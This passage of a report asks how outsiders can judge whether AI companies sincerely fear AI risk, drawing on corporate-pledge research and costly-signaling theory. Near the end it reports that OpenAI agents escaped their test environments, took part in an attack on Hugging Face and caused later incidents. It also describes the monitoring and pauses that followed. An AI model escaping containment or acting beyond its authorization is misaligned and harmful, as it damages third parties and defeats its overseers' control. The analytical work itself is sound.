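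The political scientist Christopher Fariss disputes the whole pattern. In *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017), he argues that human rights monitors have become stricter, so the same conduct earns a worse rating now than it did decades ago. Because ratifications have also accumulated over time, ratification appears to be associated with abuse. When he corrects for the stricter standard, ratification is associated with better conduct. Other political scientists have questioned his correction, and the matter is not settled. Counts of AI incidents have the same problem, since a developer that looks harder for dangerous behavior in its models will have more of it to report.

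The 2019 *Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation* is the closest case to a public letter about AI risk. In it, 181 chief executives from the Business Roundtable, a lobby group for large US companies, committed to serving workers, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. For *Was the Business Roundtable Statement on Corporate Purpose Mostly for Show?* (2020), Bebchuk and Tallarita contacted 173 of the companies to ask who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that answered, 47 said the chief executive had approved it, not the board. Boards normally vote on major changes, so Bebchuk and Tallarita infer that the executives did not expect the statement to change much.

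The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the executives were insincere. Most companies did not reply, and two that did said the statement described what they were already doing. A company that already treated its workers well would have had no change for its board to approve. Later research tested that possibility. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, read two years of corporate documents from 128 signatories and found that most kept governance guidelines that put shareholders first. When shareholders proposed changes to implement the statement, none of the companies agreed that the statement required any changes. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2024), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, found no evidence that signatories had looked after their other stakeholders as the statement described, either before or after signing.

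On the other side, Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, found that signatories were slightly more likely than other public companies to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. They also had higher ratings for their treatment of workers, communities and the environment, both when they signed and later. The evidence from Russia is stronger, because leaving a market costs money. The ratings came from Refinitiv, which developed its scores from an older product called Asset4. Jiang and colleagues found that Asset4 was one of the ratings that rose when a company merely announced a climate target, so the signatories' higher ratings may partly reflect their announcements.

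Given this evidence, it seems fair to start with a 60% to 70% chance that an institution will meet a specific, dated target it sets itself. The estimate should be lower if the pledge names no date, as the buybacks show. If the pledge is broad and nobody outside can check it, there is little reason to expect the pledge itself to change anything. These figures are rough and describe conduct rather than belief. They may also be too low, because researchers tend to study pledges that already look suspicious.

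### The nuclear operators who inspected each other

Self-regulation has worked better in the US nuclear power industry. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, the companies that ran the country's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect one another. In his 1994 book about INPO, Joseph Rees called the companies "hostages of each other", because another accident anywhere might have turned the public against every plant in the country.

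INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who are hard to fool because they know what a badly run control room looks like. They watch the operators at work, list what is wrong and grade the plant. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it shares them with the chief executives of the other companies when they meet, so the head of a poorly run plant is embarrassed in front of the people whose business that plant endangers.

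A bad inspection is expensive as well as embarrassing. The companies buy much of their insurance from a mutual insurer that they own together, which requires them to belong to INPO and considers their grades when it sets premiums. A plant manager who ignores INPO also risks action by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can close a plant. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO had twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, and that one of these cases ended in a shutdown.

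Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. His evidence is a detailed history of one industry, with no similar plants outside the program for comparison. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it is difficult to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. The contrast with Responsible Care is still useful, because both programs began after a disaster that damaged a whole industry's reputation. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the harm from failure in such cases often falls on the industry as a group, which tempts each company to leave the effort to others. INPO could catch and punish companies that did this, while Responsible Care had almost no way to do so.

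### What internal documents can settle

None of the studies above looks directly at what an institution believed. Tobacco and oil are the best-known cases in which outsiders eventually could.

In January 1954 the main US cigarette makers published a full-page advertisement in hundreds of newspapers. They said they put people's health above every other business consideration, and promised to fund research into whether smoking was harmful. In 1963 the chief lawyer of one of the companies, Brown & Williamson, wrote in an internal memo that the company was selling an addictive drug, nicotine. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive. The memo reached the press within weeks, and lawsuits later forced the companies to release millions more pages of internal documents. In 2006 a federal judge drew on these records when she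 ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

Lackey's fictionalized Philip Morris, whose directors all know that smoking is dangerous, is therefore not far-fetched. The tobacco documents were so damaging because of who had written and read them. A memo by the chief lawyer about what business the company is in comes much closer to showing what the people in charge thought than a worried memo from a junior chemist, which would have shown only that somebody in the company knew.

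The Exxon case is less clear-cut. In 2017 Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes compared 187 of the company's documents on climate change from 1977 to 2014. About 80% of the internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people, as did a similar share of the scientific papers by the company's researchers. Only 12% of its opinion-style newspaper advertisements did so, and 81% expressed doubt. ExxonMobil objected that many of the advertisements came from Mobil, which was a separate company until 1999. Supran and Oreskes later analyzed the companies separately and said that each had misled the public. Whichever side is right about Mobil, Exxon's management had access to its own scientists' work, which mostly matched outside research.

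In both industries the companies were more alarmed in private than in public. AI developers whose warnings of catastrophe were insincere would be less alarmed in private. Their internal records might show executives calling the danger a sales pitch, or setting a release date without asking whether the model is safe. The absence of such records from public view is weak evidence that none exist, because they often come out only after people have been hurt. When they do come out, they can outweigh any number of public statements.

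### Can empty words turn into practice?

Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen, three scholars of organizations, argued in 2013 that much of what companies say about their responsibilities is "aspirational talk", which describes what a company would like to be, and that such talk can help bring the change about. They think it can be a mistake to count a gap between words and conduct against an institution, as this report has so far. When a company announces an ideal it has not reached, its employees can cite the ideal in meetings and its critics can hold the company to it. If outsiders treat every gap as hypocrisy, companies will promise only what they already do, and critics will have no higher standard to hold them to.

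In 2012, Patrick Haack, Dennis Schoeneborn and Christopher Wickert described how this might happen at banks. The Equator Principles are a set of social and environmental standards for financing large projects such as dams and pipelines. Ten banks adopted them in 2003, and critics suspected them of doing it for appearances. The researchers argued that because the banks had told the public they were responsible lenders, they could not easily reject complaints that a particular pipeline broke the principles. Each answer committed the banks a little further, a process the researchers called "creeping commitment".

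Human rights research offers some statistical support for this. Ratifying treaties did not improve governments' conduct, but links to international civil society did. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui think the two are connected because activists use the treaties to shame the governments that signed them. On this view, even an insincere signature has some value, because it gives activists a standard that the government has accepted. The evidence is indirect, since their measure counts memberships in organizations of every kind, not cases of activists using a treaty.

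By 2002 the industry had replaced Responsible Care's old codes with a new management system, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), and had added a compulsory security program that outsiders verified. King writes in Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the program. Responsible Care did become more substantial, but only after outsiders had measured it and published an embarrassing result.

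But empty words can also make real reform less likely. Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, found that investors rewarded companies for adopting incentive plans even when the companies did not use them, and that these plans made companies less likely to adopt reforms that reduced the chief executive's power. The governments Hathaway studied may have escaped pressure in the same way.

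Both effects are plausible, and an outsider can look for signs of which one is happening. If talk is turning into practice, later versions of the pledge should be more specific, someone inside the institution should have the authority to enforce it, and critics should sometimes win an argument by quoting it. If the same general language remains after several years and no decision has ever depended on it, the institution has probably got what it wanted from the pledge.

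### The conditions for a pledge that works, and how well they fit AI

The cases differed in what the institution promised, who could check it and what happened to those who broke it.

| Pledge | Could outsiders measure it? | Who checked? | Price of breaking it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990s | Partly; members set their own goals | Members themselves | Gentle pressure from the association | Members improved no faster than others |
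| Share buybacks | Yes, but with no deadline | Each company's board | Little or none | Often unfinished, especially under powerful chief executives |
| Business Roundtable statement | Hardly | Nobody | None | Little change in governance; evidence on conduct disputed |
| 2020 emissions targets | Yes, with a deadline | Mostly nobody | Almost none | 61% to 72% met |
| Human rights treaties | Partly | Weak monitoring committees | Little, except from activists | No reliable gain outside democracies; disputed |
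| INPO | Yes, by inspection | Expert peers, with a regulator behind them | Embarrassment, higher premiums, possible closure | Probably a large gain in safety |

Six cases are too few to show which condition matters most, but they mostly support what the people who studied them concluded. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties, and that the people who impose them should be independent of the industry and well informed about it. King's later list of what successful programs have in common adds a forum where members can revise the rules. The emissions targets are an exception, because most companies met them despite facing almost no penalty for failure. Perhaps a numerical target and a deadline are enough when the goal is easy to reach.

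Measurement carries over to AI least well. A factory's emissions can be physically measured and a climate target has a known deadline, but many promises in frontier safety frameworks apply only if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. The developer usually runs the tests and decides whether a model has that ability. If it decides that none does, outsiders can't tell whether it would have kept its promises.

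In some respects AI resembles nuclear power more than the chemical industry. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and a catastrophe at one would damage all the others, so each has a reason to care how its rivals behave. Staff from one developer would also be good at spotting another's shortcuts. But the electricity companies that founded INPO mostly had regional monopolies, so they could let a neighbor's engineers inspect their plants without risking the loss of customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. Inspectors from an independent body would avoid some of this difficulty, as would the outside evaluators to whom Anthropic has offered access. But they would still lack the backing of a powerful regulator, which INPO had, unless a government provided it. Karpf objects to Anthropic's offer for this reason.

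The findings about boards also need care. Powerful chief executives were bad for buybacks because they generally preferred to keep the cash. But the head of an AI company may worry more about safety than its investors do, in which case a founder with firm control could protect an expensive commitment that an ordinary board would drop. Outsiders should find out who has the power to ignore the pledge and whether that person would gain by doing so. They can also ask, as Bebchuk and Tallarita did, whether the board voted on it.

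The earlier industries had time to learn. Responsible Care ran for more than a decade before it required outside verification of any part of its work, and its members' failures in that time did mostly local damage. A new generation of AI models can arrive within months, so a pledge that takes ten years to put into practice may take effect too late for the systems it was meant to cover.

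## Work out whether an action was costly enough to be informative

A base rate describes institutions in general, so judging a particular one requires evidence about its own conduct. The usual evidence is an action that required a large sacrifice, but the size of the sacrifice alone doesn't make the action informative, because an insincere institution might also have found it worthwhile.

### When an action separates the sincere from the insincere

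The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic for job applicants in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). He imagined an employer who cannot tell able applicants from less able ones before hiring them. An able worker is worth 2 to the employer and a less able one is worth 1. Anyone can study, but each unit of education costs a less able applicant 1 in money and effort, and an able applicant 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a required level of education and 1 to everyone else, so reaching that level raises an applicant's pay by 1.

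Suppose the required level is 1.5 units. A less able applicant would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so doesn't study. An able applicant spends 0.75 to gain 1, so does. Employers can now use the diploma to identify the able applicants, even if the course taught them nothing useful. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has this effect. Everyone studies if the requirement is below 1, and nobody does if it is above 2. If studying cost both groups the same, they would always make the same choice, so no requirement would separate them.

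Economists say that a signal separates when only one kind of sender finds it worth sending, and pools when every kind does. For a company that wants people to believe it is worried about AI risk, an action separates only if:

net cost to a sincere company < benefit of being believed < cost to an insincere company

The sincere company's net cost is lower because it values the reduction in risk for its own sake.

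Suppose delaying a new model by two months to run more safety tests would cost a developer $400 million. An insincere developer would bear that full cost. A sincere developer thinks the tests avert a risk and values that at $200 million, so its net cost would be $200 million. Whether each would delay the model then depends on how much it would gain from being believed.

| Benefit of being believed | Sincere company | Insincere company | What an outsider learns |
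|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Does not delay | Does not delay | Nothing from the lack of a delay |
| $300 million | Delays | Does not delay | A company that delays is sincere |
| $500 million | Delays | Delays | Nothing from the delay |

The delay costs $400 million in every row, but it is informative only when the benefit is $300 million. An outsider therefore has to estimate both what the company lost and what it stood to gain in customers, recruits, investment and lighter regulation. A given sacrifice is weaker evidence of sincere concern when the market rewards a reputation for safety more highly.

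Outsiders rarely know these figures, but they can turn a rough guess into a likelihood ratio. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 70% chance that being believed is worth $300 million to the company and a 30% chance that it is worth $500 million. A sincere company would delay in either case, while an insincere one would delay only if the benefit was $500 million. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, so an outsider who initially put the probability of sincerity at 50% should raise it to about 77% after seeing the delay.

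How much the company gave up also needs checking. If customers wait two months and then buy the model anyway, the company loses much less than two months of sales. If it lacked the computing power to launch on time, the delay cost it nothing. Outsiders also often depend on the company's own account of what it gave up. For example, Amodei himself said, in an interview covered by Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI by holding Claude back.

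### Four ways to pay for credibility

A company can gain credibility in ways other than losing sales. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways governments gain credibility in a crisis. A government can sink costs, for example by mobilizing troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or it can tie its hands by making a public threat, so that voters will punish it if it backs down.

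Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these methods differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. These two distinctions give four mechanisms. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. This table adapts their examples.

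| Mechanism | When does the sender pay? | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | Publicly promising to test every new model |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building a large facility for testing models |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Paying every year for checks on how the company uses its AI chips |
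| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender recovers some of the cost if it follows through | Investing in models whose workings are easier to interpret |

Tying hands burdens an honest sender less than any other method. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) explains that a sender intending to keep its word never expects to face the penalty for breaking it.

Reducible costs are the least familiar kind. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters, which are expensive in peacetime but reduce the cost of a war. A government that has built them is therefore more believable when it threatens to fight. Similarly, a developer that pays early for research into interpreting its models should find it cheaper to carry out the safety checks it has promised, so it has less reason to skip them than a competitor that hasn't done this research.

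A sender can stop paying installment costs, unlike sunk costs, which it has already paid. Quek notes that a promise of future payments may therefore need tied hands to support it. A developer that announces five years of funding for an outside safety laboratory can cancel in the second year. A contract with a cancellation fee would be better evidence than the announcement.

Many actions combine several mechanisms. A developer that delays a model and publicly promises not to release it until it passes certain tests has incurred a sunk cost in lost sales and also tied its hands. It helps to assess each mechanism separately. Sunk costs can reveal what a company wants now, but they give it no reason to behave well later. Tied hands and reducible costs do, so they still have some effect if the company's leaders are replaced or change their minds.

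In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) explain how sunk costs can fail altogether as signals. They ask how the United States could convince rival countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that spending a lot of money would not be enough, because an aggressive United States would gain even more from being trusted than a restrained one would. The aggressive one would spend the same amount, wait until it had the AI, and then exploit its advantage. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

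An insincere AI company could be in a similar position. Suppose it hopes to use regulators' trust to escape a strict law, so that being believed is worth $500 million to it but only $300 million to a sincere company. Both would then pay for the $400 million delay.

### When a pledge ties no hands

A voluntary pledge seems to tie a company's hands, since breaking it may lose the company customers and trust. Whether the pledge has any effect depends on how much the company would gain by breaking it, how large the penalty would be, and how likely outsiders are to find out.

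Suppose a company would gain $100 million by breaking its pledge. If outsiders found out, it would lose $400 million, but there is only a 20% chance that they would.

expected penalty = 0.20 × $400 million = $80 million

Suppose a company would gain $100 million by breaking a pledge, with a 20% chance of being caught and fined $400 million. The expected penalty is $80 million, which is less than the gain, so a company that cares only about money will break the pledge even though the penalty is four times the gain. To change its decision, the chance of detection would have to be above 25%, or the penalty above $500 million.

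Penalties for breaking a pledge are often a weak deterrent because the breach may go undetected. Jiang and colleagues found that 88 companies had missed their emissions targets, and the press covered three of them. If the chance of detection was therefore about 3.4%, the penalty would have to be more than 29 times the gain to deter a company. The true chance was probably higher, since an investor can read a report that no journalist covers, but emissions are easier to check than most AI pledges. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) concludes that such pledges need public verification to influence companies' conduct.

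If the chance of detection is 20%, both kinds of company would sign. The sincere company plans to keep its word, and may want to do what the pledge requires anyway. The insincere company expects to lose $80 million in penalties, but it gains $100 million by breaking the pledge, plus the value of the good publicity.

Now suppose that inspectors raise the chance of detection to 50%. The expected penalty is $200 million, so an insincere company that signs will keep the pledge and give up the $100 million. It will still sign if the reputation is worth more than that. The signature therefore may not reveal who is sincere, but sincere and insincere signers will both do what they promised, which may be enough for a regulator. INPO worked this way for US nuclear plants, whose managers had reason to fix problems whatever they privately thought about the danger.

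The penalty also has to matter to the company when it is imposed. Patell and Guest point out that a country with overwhelming power might not care what other countries thought of it. An AI developer so far ahead that its customers had nowhere else to go might not care about its reputation either. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026), a theoretical study of states in a crisis, finds that risking one's reputation is a better signal than burning money if the penalty for backing down can be made large enough, and a worse one if it can't.

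Patell and Guest suggest escrow to make the penalty more certain. The sender hands over assets that it gets back if it keeps its word and forfeits if it doesn't. In the example above, a company could add a $600 million deposit. Even with a 20% chance of detection, it would expect to lose $120 million of the deposit by breaking the pledge, which is more than it would gain. A sincere company would lose only the return it could have earned on the money in the meantime. Patell and Guest consider reducible costs like this among the more promising signals, but acknowledge that there is little precedent for using them to show restraint. An independent party would also have to decide whether the company had broken its pledge.

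### How people read costly signals

In Fearon's model, nobody bluffs, because the people receiving a signal understand what a bluffer would stand to lose. Fearon found it puzzling that people still sometimes bluff in real life. Later experiments suggest that senders may understand this logic better than receivers do.

In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek (2016) ran three experiments in which some participants sent threats and others decided whether to give way. Senders who were randomly given high resolve, meaning a stronger interest in standing firm, were more likely to pay a sunk cost to support their threat, as the theory predicts. But according to Quek's later summary, receivers were equally likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid, contrary to what the senders expected.

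Quek (2020) tested all four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults. Each participant read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant extremely costly. Participants rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings.

| Mechanism | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
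|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For the first three mechanisms, a low cost was no more convincing than no cost, possibly because, as Fearon had suggested, a small sacrifice makes people wonder why the sender didn't make a larger one. A high cost made the threat significantly more believable than a free one if the cost was sunk or tied X's hands, but not if X would pay in installments. Reducible costs made the threat more believable whether they were low or high.

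The apparent advantage of reducible costs needs some caution because the wording of the four scenarios evidently affected people's answers. A threat that costs nothing should be equally believable under every mechanism, but its average rating varied from 3.11 to 4.45. That 1.34-point gap is larger than the improvement that a high cost produced under any of the other three mechanisms. Comparisons within a row are therefore more reliable than comparisons between rows.

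The results also show that people partly believe cheap talk. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of participants found a threat credible even though it cost nothing to make. An AI company may therefore benefit somewhat from a statement that should carry almost no weight, which gives it less reason to take a costly action that would be more informative.

Professional experience doesn't seem to make people read signals the same way. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, tested members of the Israeli Knesset. Both sunk costs and tied hands made a threat more credible, which is more encouraging than Quek's 2016 result. But members varied a lot in how credible they found the signals, and their general views on foreign policy explained the differences better than their military or political experience did.

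People also seem harder to reassure than to alarm. In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on the US public, participants saw mobilizing a small part of an army as a credible sign of aggression, but did not see removing even a large part as conciliatory.

All these experiments concern countries and armies, so they are only indirect evidence about AI companies. But an AI company that wants people's trust is also trying to reassure them, and if the same bias applies, its critics may dismiss a costly sacrifice. Its supporters may make the opposite mistake and believe a promise that costs the company nothing. Outsiders can guard against both mistakes by estimating an action's costs and benefits to the company before judging how convincing it is.

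### Where the price can mislead

A $400 million loss that could ruin a startup might barely affect a company with large advertising profits. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) modeled senders who differ both in what they would do if nobody were watching and in how easily they can improve on that for show. As the reward for a good impression grows, their actions reveal more about how easily they can improve their behavior for show and less about what they would do unobserved.

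But this problem doesn't necessarily make a signal worthless. *Stakes and Signals* compared similar Brazilian students who took the same standardized test either as a routine school assessment or for admission to top universities. When admission was at stake, the score gap between rich and poor students widened, probably because the rich prepared more, but the scores also predicted college performance better. An outsider should therefore measure a sacrifice against the company's resources, but shouldn't dismiss it just because the company is rich.

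Companies can also pass costs on. A developer may charge its customers more to recover the cost of extra testing, especially if a law makes its competitors run the same tests. Contracts can also shift the losses from a failure. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that provides an AI model to other firms that build products with it, and assumes that only those firms suffer fines or a damaged reputation when the model causes an accident. Where that assumption holds, a provider that promises its model is safe has little to lose if the promise is wrong. So an outsider should check whether the company that announced an action also bore the expense or risk.

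The opposite problem is that a signal can be too costly even for an honest party. In Spence's model, if half the applicants are able and nobody can signal, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. If the employer requires 1.5 units of education for the higher wage, an able worker earns 2 but spends 0.75 on education, which leaves 1.25, less than without signaling. Frankel and Kartik's *How Wasteful is Signaling?* calculates the share of the gains that senders use up in this way. In one family of models it is B ÷ (B + S), where B measures how strongly the reward responds to a better reputation and S measures how strongly the better senders' cost advantage grows. If B and S are equal, half the gains are lost.

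Yoder argues that governments face this problem more often when they try to reassure than when they threaten. A peaceful country may refuse to cut its army to prove its good intentions, because doing so would also expose it to other enemies. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, raises a similar difficulty for AI developers. They can send some signals without changing their conduct much, but more demanding signals may be incompatible with competitive success.

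The difficulty is worse for a company that believes the race argument. In the example of the two-month delay, the sincere company might expect the delay to help a reckless rival take the lead. If it values that harm at $250 million, its net cost rises from $200 million to $450 million, which is more than the insincere company's $400 million. If being believed were worth $420 million to each company, only the insincere one would delay. This is an extreme case, but it shows why a refusal to slow down is not, by itself, strong evidence of insincerity. A sincere company in this position could still send signals that don't help its rivals, such as admitting inspectors.

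It can also be unclear which concern motivated a sacrifice. Yoder notes that a government's cooperation on one issue may reveal little about its aims on another. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, for example, could show that the company is willing to lose business over military uses of AI without showing what it would give up to prevent humans from losing control of AI.

Finally, the timing of a sacrifice affects how informative it is. Yoder warns that a rising country has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do once it is strong. His example is China in the early 2000s, when American observers could not tell whether it was cooperating because of its long-term aims or because it needed to avoid opposition. A young AI company similarly depends on the goodwill of investors, recruits and regulators, so its sacrifices in those years are weaker evidence of its intentions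 than those it makes once it leads the market and could manage without it.

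## Examine actions that cost AI companies money or time

In February 2026 Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract because it would not lift two restrictions on the use of its models. Between July and September OpenAI stopped some of its training after its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, got out of their test environments. In December both companies said they had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, and they kept the details to themselves. Supporters can cite each of these actions as proof of sincerity. To compare them fairly, an outsider should ask the same questions about each:

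- What did the company give up, relative to its size?
- Could it foresee the cost? A company that stumbles into a loss has not chosen to make a sacrifice.
- Who forced it? If a law or an angry customer would have required the action anyway, it reveals little.
- Did the company reverse it later?
- Did it pay off? A gain weakens the evidence only if the company could have expected it.

### Anthropic's refusal to lift two military limits

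Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon later demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions: mass domestic surveillance, and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. The day before the Pentagon's deadline, Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience accede to their request". (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.)

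On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Duffy explains in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that Congress wrote the relevant laws with foreign threats such as the Chinese company Huawei in mind. Hegseth also said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, but neither of the laws Duffy considers would allow him to demand this. The Pentagon's formal letter was narrower. Amodei (2026) writes in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts and left the vast majority of customers unaffected.

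The contract was a small sacrifice. Anthropic's run-rate revenue (current sales projected over a year) was roughly $14 billion in February, according to The Decoder. The full $200 million, even if the Pentagon had paid it in one year, would have been about 1.4% of that. The designation threatened to cost much more. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, told a court that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the value of the contract. Rao had a reason to stress the damage, since Anthropic was suing over it, just as Amodei had a reason to reassure customers.

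Anthropic could foresee most of this. In his refusal, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label the company a supply-chain risk, and use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force it to remove the safeguards. Duffy notes that more than a week before the deadline, a senior defense official told a reporter that the Pentagon would make sure Anthropic would "pay a price". The company may not have expected Hegseth's first announcement to be so broad, though.

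Within hours of the designation, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. It said it had secured every limit Anthropic wanted and more, including a ban on using its models for high-stakes automated decisions. Duffy acknowledges some significant structural safeguards in the deal, but points out that OpenAI can enforce the limits only by ending the contract. OpenAI may have protected the same principles while keeping some influence over how the military uses AI, or it may have taken a rival's business and accepted limits it could hardly enforce. The public mostly took the second view. According to Quartz, ChatGPT uninstalls rose 295% in a day, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a 775% rise in one-star reviews. OpenAI probably didn't foresee this reaction, so its losses are not evidence of what it was willing to give up.

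Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that more than a million people signed up for Claude each day that week. The company was also losing partnerships with defense contractors. Its run-rate revenue passed $19 billion within weeks, but the dispute may have contributed little to that growth, which The Decoder credits mainly to demand for Anthropic's AI models and coding tools and Quartz attributes mostly to business customers. Fortune (2026) reported that by June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Claude.

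The legal outcome is still mixed because the government issued two designations under separate laws. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled against one, finding that officials wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticizing the government, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considered authorized. The dissenting judge thought that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covers. The judges disagreed about the law, but all assumed that Anthropic might really enforce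 its limits. In October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to do so.

A skeptic could argue that Anthropic gave up about 1% of its revenue in return for weeks of flattering publicity. Quartz cites credit card data showing that new paid subscriptions surged after the first reports of the dispute, in the weeks before Amodei's statement, so the company may have known that the public supported it. Conceding could also have damaged its reputation, as OpenAI's experience suggests.

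But a company that cared only about its image might have been able to accept terms like OpenAI's, announce that it had protected its principles and keep the contract. It isn't clear that the Pentagon would have offered Anthropic those terms. Even so, Anthropic refused when it knew that a hostile government was threatening much more than the contract, and it was still fighting the designation in court months later. This is fairly good evidence that its leaders cared about the two limits.

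Anthropic's objections to fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance are poor evidence that it worries about losing control of AI, because a company without that worry could hold both positions. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he thought current models were too unreliable to power them. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and that Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make the systems more reliable. His objection to mass surveillance was about civil liberties, which relates more closely to the concentration of power than to loss of control.

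Anthropic may also have made a larger sacrifice by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which Amodei says in his statement cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. The figure is his own, and he cited it to persuade the Pentagon that Anthropic was on its side. Rivalry with China explains this decision at least as well as concern about dangerous AI does.

### OpenAI's training pauses

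OpenAI's pauses are more relevant to loss of control, because they followed actions by its models that nobody had authorized. In July, thousands of its agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Separately, on August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the "Critical" level in its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help.

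OpenAI stopped several activities, which people often describe as a single pause. Inference means running a model, and reinforcement learning is a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the Hugging Face attack | Inference by frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Until OpenAI had checked each workload |
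| Apparently late July | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| From August 7 | Internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | Until the work met them |
| On hold as of August 18 | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | No end date given |
| After an escape on September 20 | Training of the most advanced models, and inference by the most capable ones | Until OpenAI had fixed and tested the gap |

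Smaller training runs and evaluations continued in August, as did work on Astra that met the new rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no dollar figure. It does quantify one ongoing expense, the new monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

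The start date of the two-week pause is uncertain. *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the company did not answer when asked in August for the date. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) later placed it in late July. If so, the pause was already over when OpenAI announced it on August 18, and outsiders had no chance to check whether it was happening.

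Astra's delay was also short. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI said on September 1 it would soon release the model broadly but initially limit its most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers. The release began within days, Fortune (2026) reported, about a month after OpenAI's warning.

Legal exposure could explain much of this. A company whose software has just broken into someone else's computers has to prevent a repeat, whether or not it worries about human extinction. OpenAI has since admitted to dozens more incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. Members of Congress were also pushing for an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. TechSpot wondered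 how far a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced the slowdown, but the Sanders post it reproduced is dated August 10, after the Astra restrictions and probably after the two-week pause began.

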